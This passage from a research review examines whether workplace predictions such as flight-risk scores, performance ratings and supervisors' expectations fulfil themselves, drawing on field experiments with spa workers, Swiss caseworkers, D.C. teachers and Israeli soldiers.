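Wu and Liu also examine several rival explanations, and some of their arguments against them are convincing. Managers in both groups held about the same number of conversations, and research assistants graded the managers' notes as equally good. If unpredictable conversations had made workers feel watched, they might have worked harder or missed fewer days, but attendance and sales didn't change. Being studied might have changed how managers behaved, but it should have affected both groups equally.

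Wu and Liu have a weaker answer to the most important rival explanation, which is that the unhappiest workers may already have decided to leave. If so, talking to them is mostly wasted effort, and there is no need to suspect the manager's motives. Wu and Liu report that unhappy workers who had a conversation within two weeks of a bad spell were 3.4 percentage points less likely to quit, or 5.0 points in the stores that received lists. But somebody who resigns three days after a bad week cannot have a conversation in the second week. Early leavers therefore end up in the "no conversation" group, and conversations would look helpful even if they did nothing.

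The random stores could have provided a much better test. Chance decided which unhappy workers in those stores had a conversation in a given week, so the researchers could have compared the workers who were picked with those who were not. The draft reports no such comparison.

The draft's list of rival explanations omits a further possibility. Random and directed lists led to the same number of conversations, but probably not with the same number of people. With a quarter of the staff drawn each week, nearly everyone who stayed for six months in a random store would have had at least one conversation, while a worker in a directed store who was always cheerful might never have had one. If the first conversation with a manager does more good than the fifth, random lists would work better even if workers never thought about motives.

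### What the spa managers did not know

The managers did not know how the researchers had drawn up the lists, or that other stores used a different method. The company told them only that the method was reasonable. No manager was told that a particular worker was likely to leave, so the design ruled out the reactions that practitioners fear, such as withdrawing training. Managers also received instructions on what to do with the names, whereas a manager who sees a score on a dashboard may get none.

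The experiment therefore tests whether kindness is less effective when managers single out likely leavers for it. In an interview for Rotman Insights Hub's *The case for randomizing a manager's time and attention*, Liu said that giving attention to employees who have recently reported stress "could actually backfire". This claim goes beyond the results, since directed attention made workers more satisfied and less stressed and, by the best estimate, slightly reduced quitting.

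Targeting by store looks more promising than targeting by person. In the half of the stores with higher turnover before the trial, conversations of either kind cut monthly attrition by 2.9 points, compared with 0.3 points in the other half. A chain could use predictions to choose the stores and then have managers there talk to everyone, without singling anyone out. This would suit the practitioners who want managers to see only group figures.

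Employers can also reduce quitting without singling anyone out or involving managers. Strategic Management Explorer describes a 28-week trial with more than 7,000 workers at a large spa chain in China. Twice a week, workers received messages about how a successful senior colleague's performance had developed since that colleague's first month. Attrition among new workers fell by 11 to 12 percent.

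### When managers choose whom to help

In a supermarket experiment, managers knew they were supposed to prevent resignations but had to work out for themselves who might resign. *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2020) reports the experiment, which took place in a chain of 238 grocery stores in an eastern EU member state. The chain's cashiers earned about the minimum wage, and 70 to 90 percent of them quit each year.

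In September 2015 the chief executive and the head of personnel wrote to the managers of 60 randomly chosen stores. They asked the managers to "do what you can" to lower the quit rate, and in particular to talk to employees, train new ones well and listen to their problems. They named no individuals but pointed out that half of those who leave do so in their first few months. Managers of another 59 stores got the same letter and material about careers in the company, managers of 60 stores got only the career material, and managers of 59 stores got nothing.

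The letter reduced the monthly quit rate, from about 7 percent, by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points (a fifth to a quarter) over the next nine months. In the stores that also had career material to hand out, the fall came about three months later. The career material alone had no clear effect. By the following summer, the effect of the letter had disappeared. The company sent a reminder to half of the stores that had received the letter, and their quit rate fell by 2.5 percentage points in October 2016, but this effect disappeared within weeks.

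Managers seem to have concentrated on the people they thought most likely to leave, such as new cashiers and employees with personal problems. One manager visited the home of an employee with a drinking problem and suggested treatment. Outside raters who read notes of interviews with the managers judged that 28 percent of managers who got only the letter had talked more to particular groups of workers, compared with 16 percent in the control stores. New cashiers who quit within three months also reported more attention from their supervisor after the letter than similar leavers had reported before it, although the evidence is statistically weak.

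The supermarket managers were thinking about the risk that employees would leave, and fewer people left. This is useful evidence that managers don't inevitably write off someone they suspect may leave. But a letter from the chief executive had told these managers to respond with attention. Managers who receive a flight-risk score without such a letter might respond differently.

The experiment cannot show that choosing likely leavers worked better than talking to everybody, because no group of managers had to spread their attention at random. It does suggest that managers' knowledge of their staff helped, since the letter had a bigger effect under managers who had been with the company longer and no effect in stores where the manager changed during those nine months. But a new manager may never have read the letter, so knowledge of the staff isn't the only possible reason.

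Managers who got the letter spent roughly 20 minutes more per day on their staff and about the same amount less with customers, and sales did not rise. The company did not reward anyone for keeping cashiers. Of ten managers from the stores with the letter who later moved to another store, only one got a promotion, and four went to smaller stores. Friebel and colleagues think this is why the effort faded. An employer that tests a flight-risk score for only three months could easily mistake the effect of a temporary burst of attention for a lasting one.

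### Caseworkers who saw a forecast

The best test of showing people an individual forecast comes from outside the workplace, where the forecasts did partly fulfil themselves. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses a trial in public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. After a first meeting with a newly unemployed person, the caseworker filled in a questionnaire and guessed how long the person would need to find a job. A statistical model then forecast this in days, and the software showed the forecast to the caseworker for a randomly chosen half of the cases. The analysis covers 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014.

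The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but seeing the forecasts led them to give more help to people expected to find work quickly. When the model forecast 90 days of unemployment or less, caseworkers who saw the forecast were about 6 percentage points more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month. Those job seekers also became about 7 points more likely to find work within three months, and their later earnings were no lower. When the forecast was longer, seeing it changed little. By twelve months, there was no statistically significant effect on the chance of having found a job, whatever the forecast.

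The model predicted poorly, explaining less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3 percent for the caseworkers' guesses. When caseworkers did not see the forecasts, people with a short forecast were no more likely to find work within three months than people with a forecast of 91 to 180 days. When caseworkers did see them, the difference was about 7 percentage points, according to the regression results. The forecasts became informative about early exits only when caseworkers acted on them, but an agency that looked only at cases where caseworkers saw the forecasts would have concluded that the model could identify people who would soon find a job.

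In the terms used for Maria, *p*₁ was greater than *p*₀ for an early return to work, so the short forecasts were self-fulfilling. They also helped the people concerned. There is no sign that long forecasts prolonged anyone's unemployment.

Arni and Körtner explain the behaviour by fear of blame. If a supervisor knows that the model expected a quick exit, the caseworker cannot easily put a slow one down to a difficult case. In the simple version of their model, supervisors tolerate a duration of *κp*, where *p* is now the forecast in days and *κ* is a measure of leniency. If the caseworker expects the case to last *b* days without extra effort, and an effort of *e* shortens it to *b*(1 − *e*), then avoiding blame requires

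*e* ≥ 1 − *κp*/*b*

For example, if a caseworker expects a case to last 120 days and the supervisor allows exactly the forecast time (*κ* = 1), the caseworker must shorten the case by a quarter when the forecast is 90 days and by half when it is 60. If the caseworker expects 300 days and the forecast is 60, the target is hopeless, so the caseworker has little reason to try. This fits the finding that meetings increased most, by about 13 points, when both the model and the caseworker expected a short spell.

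When caseworkers could not see the model's forecast, they did not hold more meetings with people whom they themselves expected to find work quickly. This suggests that they were not just choosing easy cases to make their results look good. The blame theory assumes that supervisors looked at the forecasts and held caseworkers to them, but the study does not measure whether they did.

If the theory is right, a manager whose boss can see the flight-risk scores would look bad after losing someone with a score of 5 percent, but could blame the resignation of someone at 60 percent on circumstances. The manager would then have a reason to look after the people who were likely to stay anyway. Hiding the scores from the manager's boss might remove this incentive.

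Caseworkers differ from managers in ways that limit the comparison. A caseworker wants the client to leave unemployment, while a manager usually wants the employee to stay and may take a predicted resignation as disloyalty. Caseworkers can also threaten to cut people's benefits. And a prediction that an employee is likely to quit may well suggest that the employee is hiding something, which a forecast of days in unemployment does not. The trial is good evidence that people change their behaviour in response to a number on a screen, even a nearly worthless one, and that this can change the outcome for the person the number describes. It is much weaker evidence about how managers would change their behaviour.

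### An analogy from customer retention

Experiments of this kind are missing for employees, but companies have run them on customers, whose departures marketers call churn. Customers have no manager and less to lose by leaving, so the results are only an analogy, but they show how trying to keep people can drive them away.

In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher describe an experiment they ran with a mobile phone company in South America. The company called 54,089 randomly chosen customers and recommended a plan that would have saved them money given their past use, with a temporary credit of $15 a month if they switched. It did not call another 10,058 similar customers. Over the next three months, 10.0 percent of the customers who were called left the company, compared with 6.4 percent of those who were not. The difference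 amounts to roughly 1,900 extra departures, more than twice the 828 customers who accepted the offer.

Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the call reduced customers' inertia and drew their attention to how much they had been overspending. According to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*, departures were highest among customers whose use was falling or very irregular, or who often exceeded their allowance. A retention talk could have the same effect on an employee who had never thought about what other employers pay. But the company did not use a churn score to choose whom to call, so even this trial does not test an offer to predicted leavers. Other campaigns have worked, including one at a pay-television company, where Burez and Van den Poel found in 2007 that contacting customers in advance helped to keep them.

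*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) argues that companies should target the customers whose chance of leaving would fall most if they received an offer, rather than those most likely to leave. Marketers call this reduction "lift". For an employee, lift is *p*₀ − *p*₁, the chance of leaving without the employer's effort minus the chance with it. In two field experiments with customers, targeting by lift prevented more departures than targeting by risk of leaving.

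A flight-risk score estimates, at best, *p*₀, the chance that an employee will resign if the employer does nothing. Suppose a pay review would reduce one employee's chance of resigning from 60 to 57 percent, and another's from 25 to 10. A list sorted by risk puts the first employee higher, although a review for the second would do five times as much good. If a review would make someone more likely to resign, as the phone call did with many customers, the lift is negative and the employer should not offer them one.

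This may partly explain why the directed lists did no better than random ones at the spa chain. The unhappiest workers had the highest risk, but not necessarily the highest lift. An employer can estimate lift only if it has given the same help to some people and withheld it from others like them, preferably by chance. The random lists produced such data for workers in every mood, but the directed lists could not because they hardly ever sent a manager to talk to a contented worker.

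## Do performance ratings bring about the exits and results they forecast?

A low performance rating can lead some employees to quit and those who stay to do better work. Both seem to have happened among teachers in Washington, D.C., where a rating that threatened dismissal raised voluntary departures by about 11 percentage points. Ratings that carry no threat have smaller or less certain effects.

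A rating describes past work. Employers turn it into a forecast when they assume that a person who had a poor year will have another, and set pay, promotions and dismissals to match. Employees almost always learn their rating, and their pay or job often depends on it. Studies of ratings therefore mostly show how people respond to a label that they know about and that has consequences. They show much less about what a manager would do with a private score.

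A year's rating reflects luck as well as skill, so people with very low ratings tend to do better the next year even if nobody tells them their rating. An analyst could easily mistake this improvement for the result of a self-defeating forecast. Comparing people just above and just below the cut-off between two ratings avoids this mistake, because both groups had nearly the same results that year. But everyone in the comparison was rated, so it shows how the effects of the two ratings differ, not what would have happened without ratings.

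### Missing the top rating

*Cut to the Curve* follows 6,740 employees of a multinational drug company, which it calls Pharma Co., through the ratings for 2016. The company wanted only about 20 percent of staff to receive one of its top two ratings, "Outstanding" and "Exceptional", but managers nominated 1,774 people, or about 26 percent. Over the next two months, executives above them lowered 251 of the nominees to "Solid", the rating most employees received. The other 1,523 nominees kept their top rating and form the comparison group.

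Within 18 months, 16 percent of the downgraded employees had resigned, compared with 10 percent of those who kept the top rating. Only about 40 of the 251 downgraded employees resigned, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 11 percentage points. The downgraded employees also left almost twice as often as those whose managers had rated them Solid from the start. This suggests that the gap arose because being downgraded led people to leave, not because keeping the top rating led others to stay.

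The paper's headline figure is that downgraded employees were at least 34 percent more likely to resign. It comes from a survival model, which compares the rates at which people leave over time, and it is harder to interpret than the raw percentages. The results list 283 people instead of 1,774, and give the model a log-likelihood (a measure of how well it fits) of −1,319.5. If all 283 people in such a model eventually leave, and nothing in it helps to predict who goes first, the log-likelihood is

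−ln(283!) ≈ −1,318.4

The other versions of the model match this formula about as closely, so the regressions seem to include only people who resigned. If so, the 34 percent means that downgraded leavers left sooner than other leavers, not that downgraded employees were more likely to leave. The raw gap between 16 and 10 percent doesn't have this problem.

In the version with the most controls, the estimated rate doubles. But this version lets the effect vary with the number of nominees on a team, and the doubling seems to apply to a team with no nominees, even though everyone in the comparison was a nominee. For a team with two nominees, the same coefficients imply an increase of about 40 percent.

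The two groups had similar ratings the year before, when 31 percent of the downgraded and 34 percent of the others held a top rating. The executives also had a reason for downgrading people that had little to do with individual merit. They wanted every manager who had nominated someone to keep at least one top rating, so they made more of their cuts on teams with several nominees. But the downgraded were on average 1.6 years older and had been with the company for 4.4 years, compared with 5.4 for the others. The shorter service could matter, since length of service was the strongest predictor of leaving at the English hospital trust. And when executives had to choose between two nominees on one team, they presumably tried to cut the weaker one.

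*Cut to the Curve* tests for hidden differences in performance by looking only at the sales division, where managers can base ratings on figures. The pattern was similar there, but it was no longer statistically significant when all the controls were included. A year later, downgraded and top-rated employees were equally likely to win a nomination and a top rating. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only employees who had stayed.

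Managers tried to ease the disappointment by telling downgraded employees that the rating did not reflect their work and giving them an average bonus of about $40,500, compared with $29,400 for those who kept the top rating. Downgraded employees who resigned had received about $16,000 more than those who stayed. *Cut to the Curve* concludes that money could not make up for the lost recognition. But managers may have given the largest bonuses to the people they most feared losing, and even more of them might have left without the bonuses. The study cannot show what effect the bonuses had, because the company did not downgrade a similar group of employees without compensating them.

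The reassurance about careers may not have been entirely accurate either. In the following year, 10 percent of the top-rated employees were promoted, compared with 5 percent of the downgraded. After adjustment for other differences, the downgraded still had 37 percent lower odds of promotion, but the margin of error was wide and the gap was no longer statistically significant. Some of those who left may have judged their prospects correctly.

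The study suggests that a label can make people more likely to resign even when it carries no threat and comes with extra money. One employee, whom the paper calls Chris, told his manager, "I've never been solid at anything in my whole life," and left about ten weeks later. The study doesn't show a forecast fulfilling itself, because a Solid rating is not a forecast that someone will leave, and the company badly wanted to keep the people who received it.

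The same manager explained where the money for Chris's bonus came from: "I took from Jerry, who I knew was leaving." Practitioners fear that managers will use flight-risk scores in just this way. Another manager at the company gave a woman her first top rating even though she would probably be gone within a year, because it was "a good thing to do". These two anecdotes show that managers in the same company can react to an expected departure in opposite ways, but not which reaction is more common.

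### A rating that threatens dismissal

The public school district in Washington, D.C., introduced a teacher rating system, IMPACT, in the 2009–10 school year. Dee and Wyckoff (2013) studied its effects on teachers near the cut-offs in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*. Every teacher received a yearly score between 100 and 400. For most teachers, three-quarters of the score came from classroom observations, typically three by a school administrator and two by an outside expert. For the minority who taught reading or mathematics in grades 4 to 8, half came from a statistical estimate of how much they had improved their pupils' test results. Because a model produced part of their ratings, these were closer to a machine-made score than most appraisals are.

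In the first three years the scores had these consequences:

| Score | Rating | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 175 | Ineffective | Immediate dismissal |
| 175–249 | Minimally Effective | No annual pay step, and dismissal unless the next rating is at least Effective |
| 250–349 | Effective | None in particular |
| 350 and above | Highly Effective | A bonus of up to $25,000, and a permanent raise after two such years in a row |

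Dee and Wyckoff used a regression discontinuity to compare teachers who scored just below 250 with those just above it. They left out teachers with a second Minimally Effective rating, whom the district dismissed automatically. Scores did not bunch on one side of the cut-off, as they might have if schools had raised favoured teachers' scores to get them past it, and outcomes did not jump similarly at scores where nothing changed.

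In the second year of the system, a Minimally Effective rating made teachers 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to leave. About 20 percent of teachers just above the cut-off left, so the rating raised departures by more than half. Teachers who got the rating and stayed scored 12.6 points higher the next year than similar teachers just above the cut-off. This difference is 0.27 of a standard deviation, or roughly half of what a new teacher in the district gained over the first three years of teaching.

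Rating teachers Minimally Effective thus seems to have increased the accuracy of forecasts that they would leave and reduced the accuracy of forecasts that they would go on teaching badly.

The rating also identified teachers who were already more likely to leave. Over the two years, 30 percent of teachers with a first Minimally Effective rating left voluntarily, compared with 13 percent of teachers with a higher rating. But when Dee and Wyckoff pooled both years, they found that the label itself reduced retention at the cut-off by only about 7 percentage points. Much of the 17-point gap would therefore probably have existed without the ratings. This estimate is rough because the label may have had a larger effect on teachers far below the cut-off.

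### Did the teachers who stayed really improve?

The threatened teachers seem to have improved, rather than just received higher scores from principals who wanted to save their jobs. Their pupils also did better in tests, which principals do not mark, and the outside experts saw about the same improvement in the classroom as the principals did.

A harder possibility to rule out is that the threat only changed who stayed. Teachers who privately knew they were about to do better had more reason to remain. Dee and Wyckoff doubt that teachers know this about themselves, and note that the district gets better teaching either way. But the difference matters for whether the rating made a forecast wrong, because if the weakest teachers left and nobody else changed, the forecast of poor work was never wrong about anyone.

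Of 100 teachers near the cut-off, about 80 would have stayed without the threat and 69 stayed with it. If the 11 who left because of the threat were exactly the ones who would have scored lowest the next year, the average among the remaining 69 would rise even if none of them taught any better. A rough calculation, assuming scores follow a bell curve, puts that rise at about 0.25 standard deviations, which is nearly the whole effect. Teachers surely cannot predict their own scores that well, so sorting probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, but it could explain a fair part.

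*Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019; journal version 2021) returned to the district after it had revised its evaluation system. From 2012–13, the district split the Effective band in two and called the lower half "Developing". Minimally Effective teachers still had one year to improve, while Developing teachers had two years to reach Effective.

Teachers just below the line between Minimally Effective and Developing were again about 11 percentage points more likely to leave than those just above it. The estimate rose to between 21 and 24 points when Dee and colleagues looked only at teachers very close to the line. Among teachers just below the line, those who stayed again improved by about 0.27 standard deviations. But that estimate lost statistical significance when the researchers allowed for a curved relationship between one year's score and the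 next, and it was at best marginally significant when they narrowed the comparison.

Dee and colleagues also tested for sorting. Among the teachers who stayed, those just below the cutoff had not done noticeably better in earlier years than those just above it. Sorting by past performance is therefore unlikely, though the test can't detect teachers who knew something about their future that their past scores didn't show.

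The milder Developing label seems to have raised departures without changing teachers' later scores. Teachers who received it were about 5 percentage points more likely to leave within a year than those just above the cutoff, and at least 10 points more likely to leave within two. But the result varied from year to year, and teachers who got the label in 2013–14 were 8 or 9 points more likely to stay the following year. Dee and colleagues cannot explain this and are cautious about the whole comparison.

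### When the label belongs to the school

Ratings had a far larger effect on school principals in Texas. Between 2001 and 2008, the state rated each elementary school "unacceptable", "acceptable", "recognized" or "exemplary", mainly on the share of pupils who passed its tests. *Performance Information and Personnel Decisions in the Public Sector* (Cullen, Hanushek and colleagues, 2024) compares the principals of schools just above and just below each cut-off. Principals whose schools narrowly missed "acceptable" were 38 percentage points less likely to keep their jobs, and they lost about 6 percent in pay. Missing the higher cut-offs made no significant difference to either.

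The rating was a poor guide to how good the principals were. Cullen and colleagues estimated each principal's effectiveness from pupils' progress, which the official rating largely left out. Weak principals were overrepresented at schools rated unacceptable, but principals at those schools were as likely as others to rank in the top quarter. The change of leadership did not clearly help either, since schools that had just missed the cut-off did not improve significantly more afterwards than schools that had just reached it.

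The unacceptable rating helped to bring about principals' departures, so it was self-fulfilling if it served as a forecast that they would soon be gone, but it seems to have had no effect on school results. The study does not establish whether the principals resigned or their districts removed them, so the 38 points may include many dismissals. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the stigma of running a "failing" school may have discouraged principals from staying, but also that parents, newspapers and school boards may have pressed superintendents to act. They cite Hillsborough County, Florida, where the superintendent said the state had ordered him to move four principals even though his own data showed that they were doing well.

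An unacceptable rating did not make a principal less likely to move to a better-paid or more attractive job in another district. Employers elsewhere could see the rating but were not under the same local pressure to act on it. This suggests that the rating harmed principals because people expected the district to act on it, rather than because it persuaded every employer that the principal was bad.

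A low grade for a school doesn't always drive teachers away. Cullen and colleagues describe research by Feng, Figlio and Sass (2018), who found that Florida teachers were more likely to leave a school after it received a failing grade. In New York City, however, Dizon-Ross (2020) found that teacher turnover fell after a low grade. The fall was concentrated in schools whose principals the teachers considered strong leaders, and Dizon-Ross speculates that those schools became better places to work. Whether staff leave after a bad rating may therefore depend on how their leaders respond to it.

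### Feedback with no known threat

German workplace data suggest that introducing regular appraisals can make some employees less inclined to leave. In *Performance Feedback and Job Search Behavior*, Pohlan and Steffes (2022) followed 2,261 employees of 506 private establishments through surveys between 2012 and 2019. They compared workplaces where supervisors began evaluating staff at least once a year with workplaces that did not change their practice.

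Pohlan and Steffes divided employees into higher and lower "performers" based on their pay rather than their appraisals. They predicted each person's wage from characteristics such as age, experience and education, and classed people as low performers if they earned less than predicted relative to colleagues in similar jobs. Some of these people may have received excellent appraisals. The results therefore show how relatively low-paid staff responded to a new feedback system, but not how anyone responded to a low rating.

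Employees reported how often they had thought about changing employer, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("every day"). The lower-paid group's average fell by about 0.2 after feedback began, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The fall was about 0.4 in establishments with at least 250 staff, which may have more jobs to move up to. The higher-paid group's average did not change. Lower-paid employees also became more satisfied with their jobs and less inclined to think that promotions depended on anything but objective criteria.

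It is not clear that any of them stayed longer as a result, because social security records show no statistically significant change in how many moved to a new employer. The lower-paid employees had also been thinking about leaving unusually often before feedback began, and afterwards they thought about it roughly as often as everyone else. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, just as people with unusually low ratings tend to do better the next year. The result changed little when Pohlan and Steffes adjusted for other personnel policies that companies often introduce at the same time, such as development plans, but a survey cannot measure everything that a new management team does.

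### Is it the label or the sanction?

The cases differ in what came with the label and in how much the person could do about it.

| Case | What came with the label | Could the person recover? | Effect on leaving | Effect on later results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company, cut to Solid | A bigger bonus and reassurance | Yes, at the next annual rating | 16% resigned, against 10% | No clear difference among stayers |
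| D.C., Minimally Effective, first year | A threat that many may not have believed | Yes, within a year | Up 3 to 6 points, not significant | No clear change |
| D.C., Minimally Effective, second year | A credible threat of dismissal | Yes, within a year | Up 11 to 13 points | Up 0.27 standard deviations |
| D.C., Developing | A more distant threat | Yes, within two years | Up 5 points in a year, but not in every year | No change |
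| Texas, unacceptable | Public stigma and perhaps removal | Only if the principal kept the job | Retention down 38 points | No clear change |
| Germany, new appraisals | Often a development plan | Not applicable | Fewer thoughts of leaving, no clear change in moves | Not measured |

The two years in Washington come closest to holding the label constant while the sanction changed. A teacher who scored 249 received the same rating in both years. But the first set of ratings arrived before the district had dismissed anyone for two such ratings in a row, and during a mayoral election that put the system's survival in doubt. By the time the second set arrived, the dismissals had begun. The label brought a clear improvement in performance only in the second year. In the first year, the estimated effect on scores was slightly negative, and the margin of error rules out a gain as large as the second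 year's.

The contrast between the years is weaker for departures. With the fullest set of controls, the first-year estimate is about 4 points, but its margin of error includes 11, so the rating may have driven out some teachers from the start. Ratings were also less final in the first year, when about a fifth of the teachers who initially scored below the cut-off won an appeal, compared with hardly any in the second. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the threat improved teachers' work, but only suggestive evidence that it caused the departures.

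The drug company provides the best evidence that a label alone has an effect, since the downgraded employees received more money and faced no threat. The results at the higher cut-offs in Texas are evidence against this. Principals whose schools were rated "recognized" missed out on an "exemplary" label, much as Chris missed out on a top rating, but they were no more likely to leave. One possible reason is that the Texas label described a school, while Chris's described him. Another is that Chris had something to lose, because his manager had already told the company that he deserved the higher rating.

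Pay seems to matter, but the evidence is inconsistent. In Washington, teachers who had just reached Highly Effective, and so could earn a large permanent raise by doing it again, were about 3 percentage points more likely to stay, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Their scores rose by about 0.24 standard deviations, although the gain was smaller and no longer significant among teachers closest to the threshold. Dee and colleagues report that Springer, Swain and Rodriguez (2016) found that teachers at low-performing schools in Tennessee who earned a performance bonus were more likely to stay than those who narrowly missed it. The effect was concentrated among teachers of subjects and grades with state tests. The drug company's bonuses appear to have done less, perhaps because they compensated employees for a disappointment rather than rewarding success.

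A realistic chance of recovery may decide whether a threatened person works harder or gives up. In Washington, the improvement was especially large among teachers who had missed the Effective rating by only a few points and could expect to save their jobs with a little more effort. They also had coaches and detailed notes from each observation to tell them what to change. A Texas principal had less control, because a school's rating usually depended on its weakest result in one subject for one group of pupils. The Swiss caseworkers also put in the most extra effort when a forecast set them a target they could reach.

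Evaluation can improve work without a sanction. Dee and Wyckoff describe a study of Cincinnati schools by Taylor and Tyler (2012), in which rigorous evaluation with mostly informal consequences improved teachers' results. Pupils whose teachers had been evaluated this way gained about a tenth of a standard deviation more than other pupils. Feedback may have improved teaching in Cincinnati as the threat did in Washington, where teachers got both feedback and the threat.

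To separate the effect of a rating from the effect of its consequences, an employer would have to give people the same rating and randomly vary what followed. None of these employers did that. The 11-point effect in Washington is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a flight-risk score, which rarely comes with a formal threat. But an employee who learned that her manager had marked her as likely to leave might well suspect an informal threat.

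### Ratings that come true by rule

Some low ratings predict departures almost perfectly because the employer dismisses the people who receive them. Under the revised system in Washington, 91 percent of teachers rated Ineffective were gone within a year, compared with 15 percent of those rated Effective. We can learn almost nothing from these figures about what Ineffective teachers would have done if they had been free to stay. In the terms used for Maria, the district's policy set *p*₁ close to 1, whatever *p*₀ was.

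General Electric had a harsher rule in the 1980s, when it placed 10 percent of its employees in the bottom group each year and fired them, according to *Cut to the Curve*. Because the bottom group had a fixed size, someone had to be in it however well everyone worked. Large organisations including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Google have since used some form of forced ranking, but ranking people doesn't by itself require anyone to leave.

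Ratings bring about the exits they forecast when managers have to meet a target for exits. Suppose a company tells a department of 200 people to lose its weakest 5 percent each year. The managers give their lowest rating to ten people. If four of them resign, the managers have to remove the other six. By the end of the year all ten have gone, and the company can report that its lowest rating predicted departures with complete accuracy, though it would have got the same result if the managers had picked the ten at random.

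Under a target, an expected departure can also lead to a low rating. A manager who has to lose somebody has a good reason to give the lowest rating to a person who already plans to leave, since the team would lose that person anyway. The rating then matches the departure without having caused it. If the employer later uses those records to study its ratings, it will find a strong link between low ratings and leaving. That link comes partly from the rule, partly from managers' guesses about who was leaving anyway, and only partly from people's reactions to being rated.

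Leaving out forced departures removes some of the confusion. Dee and Wyckoff did so, and noted that the effect of a Minimally Effective rating would have looked substantially larger if they had included teachers the district had to dismiss. But personnel records usually classify a departure by who ended the contract, so someone who resigns a week before a certain dismissal is counted as leaving voluntarily, even though the dismissal rule made the exit inevitable.

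## Do supervisors' expectations change how well people work?

Supervisors can get better work from people they have just met by expecting more of them. Most of the evidence comes from Israeli military courses in which researchers gave instructors false information about their trainees. The evidence from ordinary workplaces is more limited, and attempts to train managers to expect more have mostly failed.

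The teachers in Washington knew their ratings and could lose their jobs over them. In the military experiments, the researchers gave the label to the instructor and attached no money or threat to it, so any effect had to come through the instructor's behavior. A flight-risk score that only a manager sees would also have to work through the manager's behavior.

### From belief to result

Psychologists call the benefit of high expectations the Pygmalion effect, after the sculptor in Greek myth whose statue came to life. They call the harm from low expectations the Golem effect, from Hebrew slang for an oaf. In both cases, a supervisor's expectation leads them to treat an employee differently, often without noticing. The employee responds by trying harder and growing in confidence, or by giving up. The supervisor then takes the result as proof that the expectation was right.

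The difference in treatment can be slight. Dov Eden, the Tel Aviv University psychologist who led most of the workplace experiments, said in HRM Online's *Your expectations of employees can determine their performance at work* that leaders smile and nod more at people they expect a lot from, and stand closer to them.

The idea that supervisors' expectations change how well people work came from research in schools. In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported an experiment in which they told teachers in 18 classrooms that a fifth of the pupils were about to improve markedly. They had picked these pupils at random, but eight months later the pupils had gained more than their classmates on an intelligence test.

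### The boot-camp experiment

Eden and Shani tried the same thing with adults in *Pygmalion Goes to Boot Camp* (1982). They studied 105 Israeli soldiers on a combat command course with four instructors, according to *Truth 28. You Get What You Expect* in *The Truth About Managing People*. They told the instructors that a third of the soldiers had high potential for command, a third had regular potential, and the rest had unknown potential.

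The researchers assigned the labels at random, but the labels looked like the output of a predictive model. According to the trade site Call Centre Helper, the instructors believed that the researchers had combined psychometric test scores with ratings from the soldiers' previous commanders. The researchers also told them that command potential and course grades agreed in 95 percent of cases, the same figure that IBM's chief executive later gave for her company's attrition model.

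After 15 weeks, soldiers labeled "high" did best on objective tests of subjects such as tactics, navigation and shooting, followed by those labeled "unknown" and then those labeled "regular". The "high" soldiers also liked the course more and thought better of their instructors. O'Keeffe (2010), in *Hardwired Humans and...Talent Planning*, reports that the labels explained 73 percent of the variance in performance. When the researchers revealed the deception, they had trouble convincing the instructors that the labels were random.

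An effect of that size is hard to believe. If the three groups were equally large and evenly spaced, the average "high" soldier must have scored about four standard deviations above the average "regular" one, so the two groups would hardly have overlapped. That is about 15 times the gap that the threat of dismissal produced among teachers in Washington. The instructors did spend about 16 hours a day with their trainees, far more than most managers spend with their staff, but four instructors are too few to establish how large the effect usually is.

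The experiment also had no group of instructors who were given no labels for their soldiers. The "high" soldiers may therefore have gained, or the "regular" ones may have lost because their instructors gave more time to others. The "unknown" soldiers finished in the middle, which suggests that both happened to some extent, but an instructor could also have taken "unknown" as a judgement.

### How large is the effect in general?

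A leader can come to expect more of some people without their performance improving. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecy and Gender*, Dvir, Eden and Banjo (1995) gave women who led female officer cadets false information about some of the cadets. The leaders came to expect more of those cadets, but the cadets did no better on any measure. In a second experiment, the expected improvement appeared among men and women whose leader was a man, but again not among women whose leader was a woman. The results of 25 years of experiments in banks, schools, the military and a summer camp were therefore not "unequivocal", as *Researchers examine 'great expectations' in the workplace* (2008), a press release about Eden's work, described them.

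Researchers who combine experiments usually express the effect as

*d* = (average of the high-expectation group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

*Ancient Pygmalion joins contemporary management* (2000) combined 17 studies of 2,874 adults in management settings and found an average *d* of 1.13. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the high-expectation group did better than about 87 percent of the comparison group. Another meta-analysis published that year used 13 results from work organisations and found a *d* of 0.81, which on the same assumption corresponds to about 79 percent. According to Almadi (2019), *A meta-analytic review of leadership impact research* by Avolio, Reichard and colleagues (2009) found that Pygmalion experiments had the largest impact of the leadership interventions it compared. Their review probably drew on many of the same experiments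 as the earlier two, so it is not independent confirmation.

Both meta-analyses from 2000 found stronger effects in the military than elsewhere, and stronger effects for people who had started with poor results or low expectations. The larger one also found stronger effects among men. The military finding matters most to employers. An instructor with new trainees controls most of their day and has no experience of their work to compare with the label, whereas a manager who has worked with Maria, the invented laboratory technician, for four years already has an opinion of her.

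### Low expectations

There is less experimental evidence on the Golem effect because telling supervisors that randomly chosen people are hopeless would be unethical. *Pygmalion, Galatea, and the Golem* (1982), which named the effect, examined student teachers who differed in how easily biasing information swayed them. Low expectations showed up in the teachers' behavior, especially their dogmatism, and in pupils' performance on specially designed tasks.

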